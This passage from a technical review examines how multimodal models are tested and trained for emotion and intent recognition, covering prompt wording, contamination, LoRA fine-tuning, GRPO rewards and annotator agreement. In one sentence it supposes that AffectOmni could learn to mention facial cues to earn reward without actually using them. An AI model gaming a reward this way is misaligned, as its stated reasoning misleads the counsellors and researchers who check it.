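Rewording a prompt can affect accuracy as much as switching models. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) tested Llama-2-7b, an older text-only model, on choosing among four emotions for utterances from IEMOCAP. Its accuracy, averaged over the four emotions, was 44.5%. Replacing the word "Predict" with "Select" lowered it to 41.1%, and moving "angry" from first to third in the list lowered it to 40.9%. Each change lowered accuracy by more than the 2.3 points between GPT-4o and InternLM2.5 in MMLA.

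Other models may be less sensitive to changes in the prompt. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) tested 13 variations of a prompt on Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 VL 7B, which rated the feelings that images arouse in viewers. The average error of the best and worst prompts differed by at most 0.34 points. But a slight shift matters less in a rating, where it adds a little to the error, than in a choice of label, where it can change a correct "taunt" to an incorrect "joke".

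Testers can also average out the effect of the wording. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026), each system classified 12,633 texts four times, with a different wording each time. Across the runs, each of the four emotions appeared once in every position on the list, and a system's score is the mean of its runs. MIntRec's twenty labels would need twenty orders for the same balance, but three or four random orders would show roughly how much the order matters.

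Defining each label in the prompt gives a model more guidance than a bare list of labels, without training it. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* gives every system a description of each emotion, and *Visual Affect Analysis* takes its definitions from the articles that introduced the datasets. For MIntRec, one line could separate a "taunt" from a "joke", a convention that a fine-tuned model has to learn from examples. If such definitions raised MMLA's zero-shot scores a lot, that would suggest that much of the gain from fine-tuning comes from learning what the annotators meant by each label.

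Few-shot prompting adds some labelled examples to the prompt without changing the model's parameters. *Multimodal Large Language Models Meet Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Reasoning* (2025), a survey, reports that a handful of examples consistently improved on zero-shot prompting for some multimodal models. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) tested language models on people's accounts of their own emotional experiences, and no model's zero-shot accuracy exceeded 40%. Its few-shot tests used examples chosen either at random or by their similarity to the text being tested. Similar examples are probably more useful, but they also bring the test closer to training, since the model can copy the label of a near-identical case. With video, every example also adds its own frames to the prompt, which requires much more computation.

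The frames can differ between models. In EmoTrans, Hu and colleagues gave some models the full video and others a series of sampled frames, depending on what each could process. One of these models may therefore outscore another only because it received more of the clip. To measure the effect, testers would have to run the same model with, say, two, eight and thirty-two frames.

Extra reasoning has helped little. On EmoTrans, the "thinking" versions of three models, which reason at length before answering, beat the standard versions by 0.04, 0.17 and 1.99 points. On EmoBench-M, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 53.9% with thinking and 60.1% without. With thinking, its score fell from 43.2% to 21.6% on emotional speech, where the prompt has no transcript and the model, which takes no audio input, has to rely on the picture. Its score rose from 77.6% to 81.0% on opinion videos, where the prompt quotes the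 speaker. Reasoning may therefore have helped with the words and interfered with reading the face, although the two versions also ran with slightly different sampling settings. Kelly and colleagues similarly found that extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

### When the model has already met the task

Developers rarely publish everything a model was trained on, so a model in a zero-shot test may already have been trained on the task. In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2024) examined this problem in 12 language models, from GPT-3 to Vicuna. Training data may include the test items with their answers. It may also include other examples of the same task, which Li and Flanigan call task contamination. In that case, the test items are new to the model, but it has in effect already had some fine-tuning.

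Li and Flanigan searched training data for examples of each task and tried to get the models to reproduce them. For one task with free-form answers, they also checked whether a model's output matched the dataset word for word. Finding an example shows that the training data is contaminated, but finding none shows little, because the same example may appear there in another format. So they also compared each model's performance on datasets released before and after developers collected its training data. The models beat the majority baseline more often on the older datasets. The newer datasets were probably not harder, because models fine-tuned for each task did no worse on them. On tasks where contamination was impossible, the models rarely beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin.

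Those models are now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of what current models can do on new tasks. Testing a commercial model can still leak the benchmark, though. The GPT-3 models did suspiciously well on one dataset released after their training data was collected. Its creators had already tested GPT-3 on it, and Li and Flanigan suspect that OpenAI used those inputs to update its models.

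Most of MMLA's datasets are older than the models it tests, so a comparison by date isn't possible. Models have likely seen some MELD material, through scripts online or training collections such as MMEVerse, but current evidence is against large-scale memorisation of its labels. EmoBench-M uses 500 MELD clips on which a majority of three reviewers agreed with the original label. Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 48.7% on these clips and the newer Gemini-3.0-Flash scored 47.0%, far below what a model that remembered the labels would score.

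The evidence of exposure is stronger for models built specially for emotion. AffectGPT did well on three of EmoBench-M's sentiment tasks, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the tasks' similarity to its training data. It scored 77.6% on clips from MOSI, close to Gemini-3.0-Pro's 79.8%. But it scored only 18.5% on humour, where guessing between the two options would give about 50%. A score so far below chance suggests that it often gave neither permitted answer.

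Qwen2-Audio, a 7B model that takes sound but no video, scored 71.7% on acted emotional speech, almost level with Gemini-3.0-Pro at 72.1%. Hu and colleagues point out that the voice dominates in these recordings and the faces show little. Earlier training on labelled emotional speech could also explain the result, but such training would have to help little with sitcoms, because Qwen2-Audio scored only 42.7% on the sitcom dialogue in MELD.

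Such exposure raises the zero-shot score and makes the gain from fine-tuning look smaller than it is, because part of the training happened before the zero-shot test.

### How current models do

MMLA's models date from 2024, and newer ones do much better without training on the task. EmoBench-M includes two of MMLA's models, so readers can compare them with newer ones on the same questions.

| Model | EmoBench-M (%) | EmoTrans (%) |
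|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.0-Pro | 70.5 | 46.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 49.3 |
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 65.5 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.1 | 40.9 |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 47.1 | – |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6-8B | 46.5 | – |
| Random choice | 25.4 | – |

The improvement on sarcasm is especially large. On EmoBench-M's 500 sarcasm questions, MiniCPM scored 49.6% and VideoLLaMA2 55.8%, while GPT-5.2 scored 73.0% and Gemini-3.0-Pro 85.6%. GPT-4o scored only 55.1% on MMLA's 138 clips from the same dataset. MMLA's zero-shot scores therefore don't necessarily show the most a model can do without fine-tuning. The newer scores are already a little dated too, because Google has since released Gemini 4, which Kelly and colleagues tested but neither benchmark includes.

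EmoBench-M is easier than ordinary conversation in one respect, because its reviewers removed clips whose original label they disputed. Some of its tasks are still very hard. In one, the model must identify both the speaker's emotion and intent, and it seems to get credit only if both are right. Gemini-3.0-Flash scored 14.6% on this task, and random choice would score about 2%.

The EmoTrans figures average three tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 75.4% on detecting whether a person's emotion changes, 40.5% on naming the emotions before and after, and 32.0% on predicting the next emotion. The 75.4% is only about three points above the majority baseline, and nine of the fifteen standard models compared scored below that baseline. The baseline may be somewhat lower for clips with several people, because their emotions don't all change. These clips are also much harder for the models. GPT-5.4's score for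 naming the emotions drops from 48.3% on clips with one person to 21.6% on those with several.

EmoBench-M reuses published datasets, while EmoTrans has newly written questions, which are less likely to have appeared in the models' training data. Less contamination may explain part of the difference in scores. But the EmoTrans task is also more demanding, because a model must recognise both the first and second emotions in a clip to describe the change correctly.

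## Fine-tuning, what is trained and what it achieved

In supervised fine-tuning, a model receives the same prompt as in a zero-shot test and the answer it should give. For the clip of the client and his diary, that answer would be the text "intent: taunt". Zhang and colleagues use the same prompt template before and after training, so differences in wording can't explain the change in a model's score.

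### Learning a label

Training lowers a number called the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gives the target answer a low probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}; \theta)$$

Here x is the prompt with its clip, y<sub>t</sub> is one of the m tokens in the target answer, y<sub>&lt;t</sub> is the tokens before it, and θ is the model's parameters. The sum covers only the answer, so the model learns to answer the prompt rather than reproduce it.

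If "taunt" is a single token and the model is already almost certain to begin with "intent:" because the prompt requires it, nearly all of the loss comes from the label. The table shows invented probabilities for the two leading labels over the course of training.

| Stage | P(taunt) | P(joke) | Loss | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.61 | joke |
| Midway | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.92 | joke |
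| After training | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.36 | taunt |

The loss falls by almost half before the answer changes, so a model can improve for some time without becoming more accurate. Larger errors produce larger corrections. At the start, training applies an upward push of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 to the raw score of "taunt" and a downward push of 0.5 to the score of "joke". By the end, the upward push has fallen to 0.3.

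A model trained with this loss also learns how often each label occurs. If the model can't tell ten clips apart, and annotators labelled six of them "taunt" and four "joke", the loss is smallest when the model gives those labels probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for each clip. It will then answer "taunt" for all ten and get six right without having learned to recognise a taunt.

### The small matrices that training changes

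Adjusting every parameter of a 72B model takes a great deal of memory. Zhang and colleagues use Low-Rank Adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains small additions to them. Most of a language model's parameters are in large tables of numbers called weight matrices. For a weight matrix W, LoRA uses

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank r of 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Training adjusts the 65,536 numbers in A and B, which is 0.4% as many as W contains. At rank 128, the highest in MMLA, the figure is 6.25%. The constant α controls the strength of the addition, and Zhang and colleagues always set it to twice the rank.

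The matrix B normally starts as all zeros, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins. Because the original weights stay fixed, researchers can keep one copy of a large model and a small set of additions for each of MMLA's twelve tasks.

Training only small matrices doesn't seem to reduce accuracy on this kind of task. *Reasoning for Social Audio-Visual Question Answering* tests both methods with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on IntentBench-Prime (Hard), a cleaned-up version of IntentBench. LoRA scored 70.4% after one pass through the training data, while full fine-tuning took two passes to reach 69.0%. The team kept the vision and audio encoders fixed in both cases, so training could change how the language model used their output but couldn't teach the vision encoder to detect facial movements it had been missing.

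### Choosing when to stop

MIntRec has only 1,334 training clips, and Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B on them for up to 60 epochs. With so much repetition, a model can memorise the clips, so its training loss keeps falling while its accuracy on new clips stalls or drops.

To guard against this, Zhang and colleagues measured each model's validation accuracy during training and tested the saved version, or checkpoint, that scored highest. MMLA's validation set for sarcasm has only 138 clips, so one clip changes the accuracy by 0.7 points, and the choice between two good checkpoints may be largely luck.

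### MMLA's scores after training

The table compares average accuracy on MMLA before and after training. The averages pool all the test items, so MELD's 2,610 emotion clips count about nineteen times as much as MUStARD's 138 sarcasm clips. A dash means the team reported no average.

| Model | Input | Zero-shot (%) | Fine-tuned per task (%) | Instruction-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-72B | video and text | 52.6 | 69.2 | 68.6 |
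| MiniCPM-V-2.6-8B | video and text | 37.0 | 68.9 | 67.3 |
| LLaVA-OV-72B | video and text | 52.4 | 68.7 | – |
| LLaVA-Video-72B | video and text | 51.6 | 68.4 | 68.9 |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | video and text | 42.8 | 68.3 | – |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | video and text | 47.1 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | video and text | 43.3 | 67.5 | – |
| Llama3-8B | text | 44.1 | 66.2 | 64.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | text | 48.5 | 66.2 | 64.6 |
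| InternLM2.5-7B | text | 50.3 | 65.7 | 64.4 |

Fine-tuning raised every model's score in the table by at least 15 points and removed most of the differences between models. Qwen2-VL-72B scored highest, followed by MiniCPM, which had the lowest zero-shot score. The 7B multimodal models reached 67.5% to 68.3%.

Model size made much less difference after fine-tuning. The 72B version of LLaVA-Video led the 7B version by 8.3 points zero-shot, but by only 1.0 point after fine-tuning. Qwen2-0.5B, a text-only model with less than a hundredth of the parameters of Qwen2-VL-72B, scored 22.1% zero-shot. If its fine-tuned results on the separate datasets are pooled in the same way, it reaches about 62.8%, within seven points of the best score.

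Zhang and colleagues conclude that small, well-trained models can capture the meaning behind what people say at a much lower cost, but the training settings make the comparison less clear. For MIntRec, LLaVA-Video-7B had LoRA matrices of rank 128 and up to ten passes through the data, while the 72B version had rank 8 and five passes. The larger model might have done better with more training. The small differences could also mean that all the models are close to the highest score the data allow. If a clip lacks the earlier turns that determine its label, or if its gold label is doubtful, a larger model has little advantage.

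The effect of model size also varies by task. Among the fine-tuned models, Qwen2-VL-72B beat Qwen2-VL-7B by 7.2 points on sarcasm, a difference of only ten clips, and by 5.0 points on IEMOCAP's dialogue acts, where the test set is much larger. But it was 2.0 points behind on MELD's dialogue acts and 1.3 behind on MOSI's sentiment task.

After fine-tuning, text-only models scored 1.3 to 3.2 points lower than multimodal models of similar size. Differences in training could have contributed to this gap. The text-only models had the same settings on nearly every task, while Qwen2-VL-7B's settings varied from task to task, perhaps because the team tuned them. But MiniCPM and VideoLLaMA2 also had nearly constant settings and did better than Qwen2-VL-7B, so tuning the settings is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

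### One model for all the tasks

Instruction tuning uses the same loss on all twelve of MMLA's training sets at once, a total of 54,740 examples. A batch could therefore include a taunt from a sitcom, a therapist's question and a joke from a TED talk.

The results are close to those from separate fine-tuning. LLaVA-Video-72B gained 0.4 points, the two Qwen2-VL models lost 0.5 or less, MiniCPM lost 1.6, and the three text-only models lost between 1.3 and 2.0. One model can therefore replace twelve with little loss of accuracy. However, Zhang and colleagues omitted some models, including versions of LLaVA-Video and LLaVA-OV, because these models produced irrelevant text after instruction tuning. Only four of the eight multimodal models have an instruction-tuned average, so the method is less reliable than the table suggests.

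Training on related tasks together can improve results. On MIntRec, five of the seven instruction-tuned models did better than their separately fine-tuned versions. Qwen2-VL-72B improved from 81.3% to 86.3%, which Zhang and colleagues describe as the first result above human performance (85.5%). That lead is only three or four of the 445 test clips. The improvement probably comes from MIntRec2.0, which has all of MIntRec's labels and over four times as many training clips. Because MIntRec2.0 extends the earlier dataset, its training set might also contain some of MIntRec's test clips, which would inflate the score.

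The combined training data probably overlaps with MELD's dialogue-act test clips, but this seems to have had little effect. A large advantage from the overlap should have improved every model's score on that test. Qwen2-VL-72B gained 3.5 points, but two of the other three multimodal models got slightly worse.

Tasks can also interfere with each other. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 88.3% on sentiment in MOSI after separate fine-tuning but 79.5% after instruction tuning. Judging by its F1 scores, it sometimes gave an answer other than "positive" or "negative", probably because the training examples from CH-SIMS v2.0 ask about sentiment in the same words but also allow "neutral".

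Large datasets can also crowd out small ones in training. Sarcasm makes up less than 1% of MMLA's combined training data. When Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-VL models on text, images and video, they took at most 2,000 examples from each dataset to save computing power, which also evened out the mixture. Their largest image dataset has 23,266 training examples and their smallest has 556, so the cap reduced the ratio from about 42:1 to less than 4:1.

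Peng and colleagues instead control the order of training. Their model, Emotion-LLaMAv2, first learns to name emotions, then to explain them using evidence from the face, voice and words. They expect learning basic recognition to prepare the model for the harder task of explaining emotions.

### Comparison with earlier networks

Zhang and colleagues also compare their fine-tuned models with the best earlier networks, which researchers built specially for tasks such as intent or sentiment. The fine-tuned multimodal models did better on most datasets, with IEMOCAP and MUStARD as the exceptions. The team copied the earlier networks' scores from the original papers and didn't run those networks again, which leaves several differences uncontrolled:

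- **Clips:** Zhang and colleagues cleaned and corrected the samples and only "mostly" kept the original splits. Some of the older scores may therefore come from different test clips.
- **Input:** Many earlier networks were designed to use sound, and some may have received the preceding conversation. MMLA's models received one utterance as text and video.
- **Training:** Research teams differ in how much they tune a system, and in whether they report an average over several runs or a single run.
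- **Language model:** The earlier networks generally used much smaller language models, which had learned from much less text.

MMLA's models receive no sound, which puts them at a disadvantage, but their larger language models help them. The results for MIntRec2.0 suggest that the language model matters a lot. Zhang and colleagues report an improvement of 6.3 points over the earlier network, and their best instruction-tuned score is 67.0%, so the earlier network can't have scored much more than 61%. Llama3-8B scored 62.9% after fine-tuning on the transcripts alone. A large language model can therefore beat the older network without any video, and the comparison doesn't show that newer models combine face and words better. A fairer test would run the older networks on MMLA's clips with an equally large language model.

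### Answering directly or reasoning first

MMLA's models learn to output only a label. Yang and colleagues argue that understanding people's intentions requires explicit reasoning, which should also discourage shortcuts. Their model, HumanOmniV2, first describes the scene to avoid misreading the overall situation, then writes out its reasoning and finally answers.

HumanOmniV2 learned this partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own responses and receives a reward for good ones. The method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), generates several responses to one question and compares their rewards. If response i has reward R<sub>i</sub>, its advantage is

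$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ is the group's mean reward and σ its standard deviation. If one of four responses is correct and only correctness counts, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The correct response then has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the first response more probable and those of the others less probable. The gold label is enough to compute this reward, so nobody has to write an example of good reasoning. Yang and colleagues also reward the right format, and use another language model to judge the description of the scene and the logic of the reasoning.

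*Reasoning for Social Audio-Visual Question Answering* tests whether this extra work improves the answers. The team fine-tuned the same base model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, on the same questions about roughly 20,000 videos and 10,000 images, but trained it to output only the letter or letters of the correct options. The second column of scores is for IntentBench-Prime (Hard), which leaves out broken questions and questions that four text-only models all answered correctly.

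| Version of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | How it answers | IntentBench (%) | IntentBench-Prime, Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | directly | 64.6 | 63.2 |
| HumanOmniV2 | after reasoning | 69.3 | 66.9 |
| Plain fine-tuning with LoRA | directly | 70.6 | 70.4 |

Plain fine-tuning did better on both versions, and its lead grew from 1.3 to 3.5 points when the easiest questions were removed. The lead therefore doesn't come from questions that any language model could answer without the video, but it could still come from wording patterns that only a model trained on similar questions would learn.

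Direct answering also required far less computing, both in training and in use. Fine-tuning took less than 4.5 hours on four H100 processors. The team estimates from its own training runs that training HumanOmniV2 required about 11 times as much computing. HumanOmniV2 also generates an average of 527 tokens per question and takes 8.3 seconds, compared with two tokens and 1.2 seconds for the directly trained model.

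The team argues that every study of a new training method in this field should include plain fine-tuning as a baseline. On the harder questions, HumanOmniV2 beats the original model by 3.7 points, but plain fine-tuning on the same data adds 7.2. Practice on the task could therefore account for all of HumanOmniV2's improvement, which might otherwise be credited to reasoning. The argument is convincing, and the baseline takes so little extra work that there is hardly any reason to leave it out.

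The experiment doesn't show that reasoning is useless. It tested only one base model, with 7 billion parameters, and a larger model might reason better. Unlike the plain version, HumanOmniV2 both writes out its reasoning and was trained with reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Testing a model trained by reinforcement learning to answer directly would help to do so.

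The questions about lying are another weakness. Plain fine-tuning scored 58.2% on them, below the original model's 61.2%. HumanOmniV2 scored 64.0% in Yang and colleagues' test and 60.2% when the team repeated it. All of these scores are close to chance, and the difference between 58.2% and 60.2% is only four of the 196 usable videos, so these questions can't show which method is better at detecting lies.

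### What reinforcement learning may still add

In *MER-R1*, Han, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison by testing the same reasoning-trained model with and without reasoning before it named the emotions in a clip. Immediate answers generally scored higher across nine datasets, so reasoning before answering may not help even when the training is identical.

Immediate answers scored higher partly because of how the benchmarks mark them. The model named more emotions when it answered immediately, and so included more of the correct ones, but a larger share of the emotions it named were correct when it reasoned first. Several of the datasets give full credit if the right emotion appears anywhere in the answer, with no penalty for wrong additions. Immediate answers had only a slight lead on a measure that penalised wrong additions. For the client with the diary, a model that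 answers "angry, sad, amused, afraid" may score better than one that answers only "amused", even though the longer answer is less useful.

Han and colleagues respond by training the model with separate rewards for finding the correct emotions and for avoiding wrong ones. They also reward it for being more confident about correct emotions after reasoning than when it answers immediately. They report the best results so far on two emotion benchmarks and conclude that reasoning can help if the training corrects its excessive caution.

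In their comparison, the emotion model AffectGPT averages 74.8%, and its successor AffectGPT-R1, which adds reinforcement learning, averages 80.0%. AffectGPT-R1 does slightly worse on all four sentiment datasets, and its largest gains are on datasets that don't penalise predicting extra emotions. But it also improves from 62.5% to 68.4% on the open-vocabulary dataset, which does penalise this, so reinforcement learning seems to bring a real improvement there, whether or not the written reasoning contributes.

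In *AffectOmni*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve HumanOmniV2's reasoning by also rewarding reasoning that discusses people's expressions, movements and interactions, and that follows events in order. A language model checks for both, and each check adds at most 0.2 to the reward. AffectOmni scored 71.89% on IntentBench, compared with 69.23% for HumanOmniV2. Its score would also put it ahead of plain fine-tuning.

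However, these averages give eight categories equal weight, and the "when" category has only 14 questions. AffectOmni answered ten of them correctly and HumanOmniV2 eight. That two-question difference accounts for about two thirds of the improvement in the average. If every question counts equally, AffectOmni scores 69.9%, slightly below plain fine-tuning at 70.6%.

Wang and colleagues have better evidence for emotion questions, where AffectOmni beat HumanOmniV2 by 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 8.3). AffectOmni's score of 85.4% is also above the 83.2% from plain fine-tuning, but that lead is uncertain because there are only 133 of these questions.

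Wang and colleagues also argue that accuracy isn't the only goal, because people need to be able to check a model's reasoning. Another program can find the person AffectOmni mentions and mark them in the video, which would help a counsellor find the relevant moment. But the mark only shows that the person is in the video. The reward depends on what AffectOmni writes, so the model could learn to mention a furrowed brow without using it to reach its answer.

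Papers still often compare a fine-tuned model with one that has not been fine-tuned. *Unveiling the Cognitive Compass* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Omni-7B averages 50.7% on ten tests of emotion recognition, while the paper's own model, trained with GRPO, averages 65.8%. The training rewards correct answers, the right sequence of reasoning steps, suitable technical language and consistency. The 15-point difference is large, but it combines any benefit of these rewards with the benefit of training on the task.

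Reinforcement learning has a clearer advantage when there are no gold labels, since supervised fine-tuning can't work without them. Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, trained Qwen3.5-9B on unlabelled examples. The model first generates several answers. A fixed copy of the original model then writes tests that would favour one answer over another, and checks each test against the clip. An answer's score is

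$$V = \frac{\text{supporting tests passed}}{\text{supporting tests}} - \frac{\text{opposing tests passed}}{\text{opposing tests}}$$

When the client says "Great idea", a test for "taunt" might be whether he looks away from the counsellor, and a test for "praise" might be whether he smiles at her. If two of the three "taunt" tests pass and one of the three "praise" tests passes, "taunt" scores 1/3 and "praise" scores −1/3, so responses that say "taunt" get the reward.

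This raised the model's score from 64.9% to 70.9% on sentiment in MOSEI, a larger dataset related to MOSI, and from 63.1% to 69.5% on humour in UR-FUNNY. The method depends on the original model checking the evidence correctly. If the model mistakes a grimace for a smile, it will reward the wrong answer. Gold labels still seem useful. MMLA's fine-tuned multimodal models, which have 7 or 8 billion parameters, scored between 73.6% and 75.3% on humour by the same measure, despite being considerably older than the model that Ong and colleagues trained. However, they used a revised version of the dataset.

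## How answers are marked and how certain the scores are

A score is only as reliable as the gold labels it is measured against. Most of these labels come from a few people who watched or read the same clip and often disagreed about it.

### Voting on the gold label

For MIntRec, Zhang and colleagues gave five students definitions and typical examples of each intent, and each student labelled every clip independently. Students could mark a clip as unknown. An intent became the gold label if at least three students chose it, and the team dropped clips on which no intent got three votes. *MIntRec2.0* had three annotators per clip, required two matching votes, and left out clips that received three different labels.

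A narrow vote produces the same gold label as a unanimous one. If three annotators think the client with the diary is taunting his counsellor and two think he is joking, the gold label is "taunt". A model that answers "joke" then scores no better than one that answers "greet".

In about 95% of Anno-MI's counselling conversations, the gold labels are one expert's judgement rather than the result of a vote. According to *Creation, Analysis and Evaluation of AnnoMI, a Dataset of Expert-Annotated Counselling Dialogues* (2023), ten experienced practitioners all labelled the same seven transcripts, but the budget covered only one expert for each of the other 126. The experts could also read the utterances before and after the one they were labelling, which MMLA's models can't do.

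### Agreement beyond chance

Two annotators who pick labels at random will sometimes match. Kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

P<sub>o</sub> is the observed share of clips on which the annotators agree, and P<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than by chance.

Suppose two people label the same 100 clips. Each calls 80 clips sincere and 20 sarcastic, and they give the same label to 80 clips. By chance, both would say "sincere" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the clips and "sarcastic" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so P<sub>e</sub> is 0.68. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. If both people had used the two labels equally often, P<sub>e</sub> would be 0.5, and the same 80 matches would give a kappa of 0.6.

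Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to larger groups by counting the pairs of annotators who agree. When five annotators split three to two, four of the ten possible pairs agree. The table gives the figures that Zhang and colleagues list for MMLA's datasets.

| Dataset | Annotators per clip | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| MIntRec, intent | 5 | κ = 0.88 |
| MIntRec2.0, intent | 3 | κ = 0.69 |
| MELD, emotion | 3 | κ = 0.43 |
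| IEMOCAP, emotion | 3 | κ = 0.40 |
| MELD and IEMOCAP, dialogue act | 3 | over 80%, not corrected for chance |
| MUStARD, sarcasm | 3 | κ = 0.59 |
| Anno-MI, therapist | 10 on seven transcripts, otherwise 1 | κ = 0.74 |
| Anno-MI, client | 10 on seven transcripts, otherwise 1 | κ = 0.47 |

Researchers often call a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 "moderate" and one between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial". These bands are only conventions, but the differences in the table are large. Annotators agreed far more about sitcom characters' intentions than about their emotions.

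The gap between the two intent datasets probably has several causes. *MIntRec2.0* added ten intents, some close to existing ones (such as "acknowledge" and "agree"), and a tag for utterances that fit none of the thirty. MIntRec also contains only clips for which a majority of annotators chose the same label. If the 0.88 was calculated only on those clips, it overstates how well people agree on sitcom dialogue in general.

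A single kappa can hide large differences between labels. *Modeling Motivational Interviewing Strategies On An Online Peer-to-Peer Counseling Platform* (2022) reports annotator agreement separately for each kind of remark by volunteer listeners, using Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance. Alpha was 0.95 for open questions, 0.59 for reflections and 0.42 for attempts to persuade. Annotators can recognise a question by its form, but to label persuasion they have to judge what the listener was trying to do.

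Clients may be harder to label for a similar reason. A client who says "I suppose I could cut down a bit" might be taking a first step towards change or trying to end the conversation. *Understanding Client Reactions in Online Mental Health Counseling* (2023) reports agreement of 0.67 for counsellors' utterances and 0.59 for clients'. The gap is smaller than in Anno-MI but in the same direction.

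The AnnoMI study also offers a more encouraging figure. It counted how often each expert used each label in a session, and measured how far the experts' counts agreed. For change and sustain talk, this measure, the intraclass correlation, was around 0.9, where 1 is perfect. But it describes the average of ten experts, which is much more stable than one expert's count. The standard conversion for a single expert is

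$$\text{ICC}_1 = \frac{\text{ICC}_{10}}{10 - 9 \times \text{ICC}_{10}}$$

An average of 0.9 becomes 0.9 / 1.9, or about 0.47. Most transcripts had only one expert, so the lower figure is the better guide to the gold labels that MMLA uses.

### How high a score can go

When annotators disagree, even an ideal model can't score 100%. Suppose 70% of people would call a clip a taunt and 30% a joke, and three of them vote on the label. "Taunt" wins 78% of the time, and "joke" wins the rest, when at least two of the voters happen to come from the minority. Over many such clips, a model that always gives the more popular answer scores 78%, and no model can do better on average. With five voters, it would score 84%.

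A new annotator scores lower than this model. Like the other annotators, they give the minority answer 30% of the time, so they match the three-person vote on only 61% of the clips. A model can therefore score higher than a person by always giving the typical answer, without understanding the clips any better.

Kappa alone doesn't determine the ceiling, because disagreement can be spread evenly across clips or concentrated in some of them. In both invented datasets below, two people agree on 58% of the clips.

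| | Every clip splits people 70:30 | 16% of clips are unanimous, the rest split 50:50 |
|---|---|---|
| Two people agree | 58% | 58% |
| A new annotator matches the vote | 61% | 58% |
| The best possible model matches the vote | 78% | 58% |

MELD's emotion labels resemble these examples. If chance agreement is about 30%, its kappa of 0.43 means two annotators agree on roughly 60% of the clips. The best fine-tuned model in MMLA, Qwen2-VL-72B, scores 68.8% on MELD, so the ceiling must be higher than the one in the last column, though it could still be well below 100%.

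Disagreement between annotators is probably part of the reason models average below 70%, especially on emotion and client talk, though Zhang and colleagues treat these scores as a sign of how limited current models are. Disagreement explains much less on MIntRec, where annotators agreed closely (kappa of 0.88), so a model that scores 60% there has made many avoidable mistakes.

### Keeping the disagreement

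Researchers who regard disagreement as noise try to reduce it. *MIntRec2.0* gave its annotators a guidebook and let them start only after they had labelled some practice examples accurately. For CH-SIMS v2.0, seven people rated each clip, and the team discarded the highest and lowest ratings and averaged the other five. These measures make sense if annotators disagree because they are careless or have misunderstood a definition.

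Dropping disputed clips also changes the mix of clips in the test. In MIntRec, intents with clear cues, such as thanking and leaving, more often received four or five of the votes. Clips with weaker cues were therefore more likely to fall short of a majority and be dropped. Those are presumably the clips on which a model would have to weigh the words against the speaker's face and tone.

The opposite view is that disagreement is part of what a benchmark should measure. A remark can be partly a joke and partly a complaint, and a three-to-two vote records this better than either label alone. *MIntRec2.0* assumes that each utterance has a single intent, so it cannot label a remark as both. The AnnoMI study suggests that later work could treat some of its labels as probabilities, and its dataset includes every expert's labels for the seven shared transcripts.

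A benchmark can use such votes by comparing the model's probabilities with the annotators' shares. If q<sub>k</sub> is the share of annotators who chose label k, and p<sub>k</sub> is the probability the model gives it, one simple score is their overlap:

$$\text{overlap} = \sum_k \min(p_k, q_k)$$

The table applies this to a clip that three annotators called a taunt and two a joke.

| Model | P(taunt) | P(joke) | Answer | Accuracy | Overlap |
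|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.05 | taunt | right | 0.65 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.45 | taunt | right | 0.95 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.55 | joke | wrong | 0.85 |

Models A and B have the same accuracy, even though A gives almost all its probability to one label for a clip that annotators disagreed about. Model C has the lowest accuracy, but its prediction is closer to the annotators' opinions than A's.

However, three or five votes give only a rough picture of what people in general would say. If the public is evenly split on a clip, a panel of five will still vote five to nothing or four to one more than a third of the time. The 20 votes per image that Chen and colleagues collected are far more informative, but expensive. With smaller panels, a practical compromise would be to report accuracy separately for clips with unanimous and divided votes. MMLA's single labels don't allow either kind of scoring.

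### Accuracy and two kinds of F1

Accuracy also depends on how common each label is. The F1 score looks at one label at a time and combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the model's "taunt" answers that are right. Recall is the share of the real taunts that the model finds. F1 is high only if both are:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

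Macro-F1 is the plain average of the labels' F1 scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Weighted F1 weights each label's F1 by that label's share of the test set, so common labels count more, as they do in accuracy.

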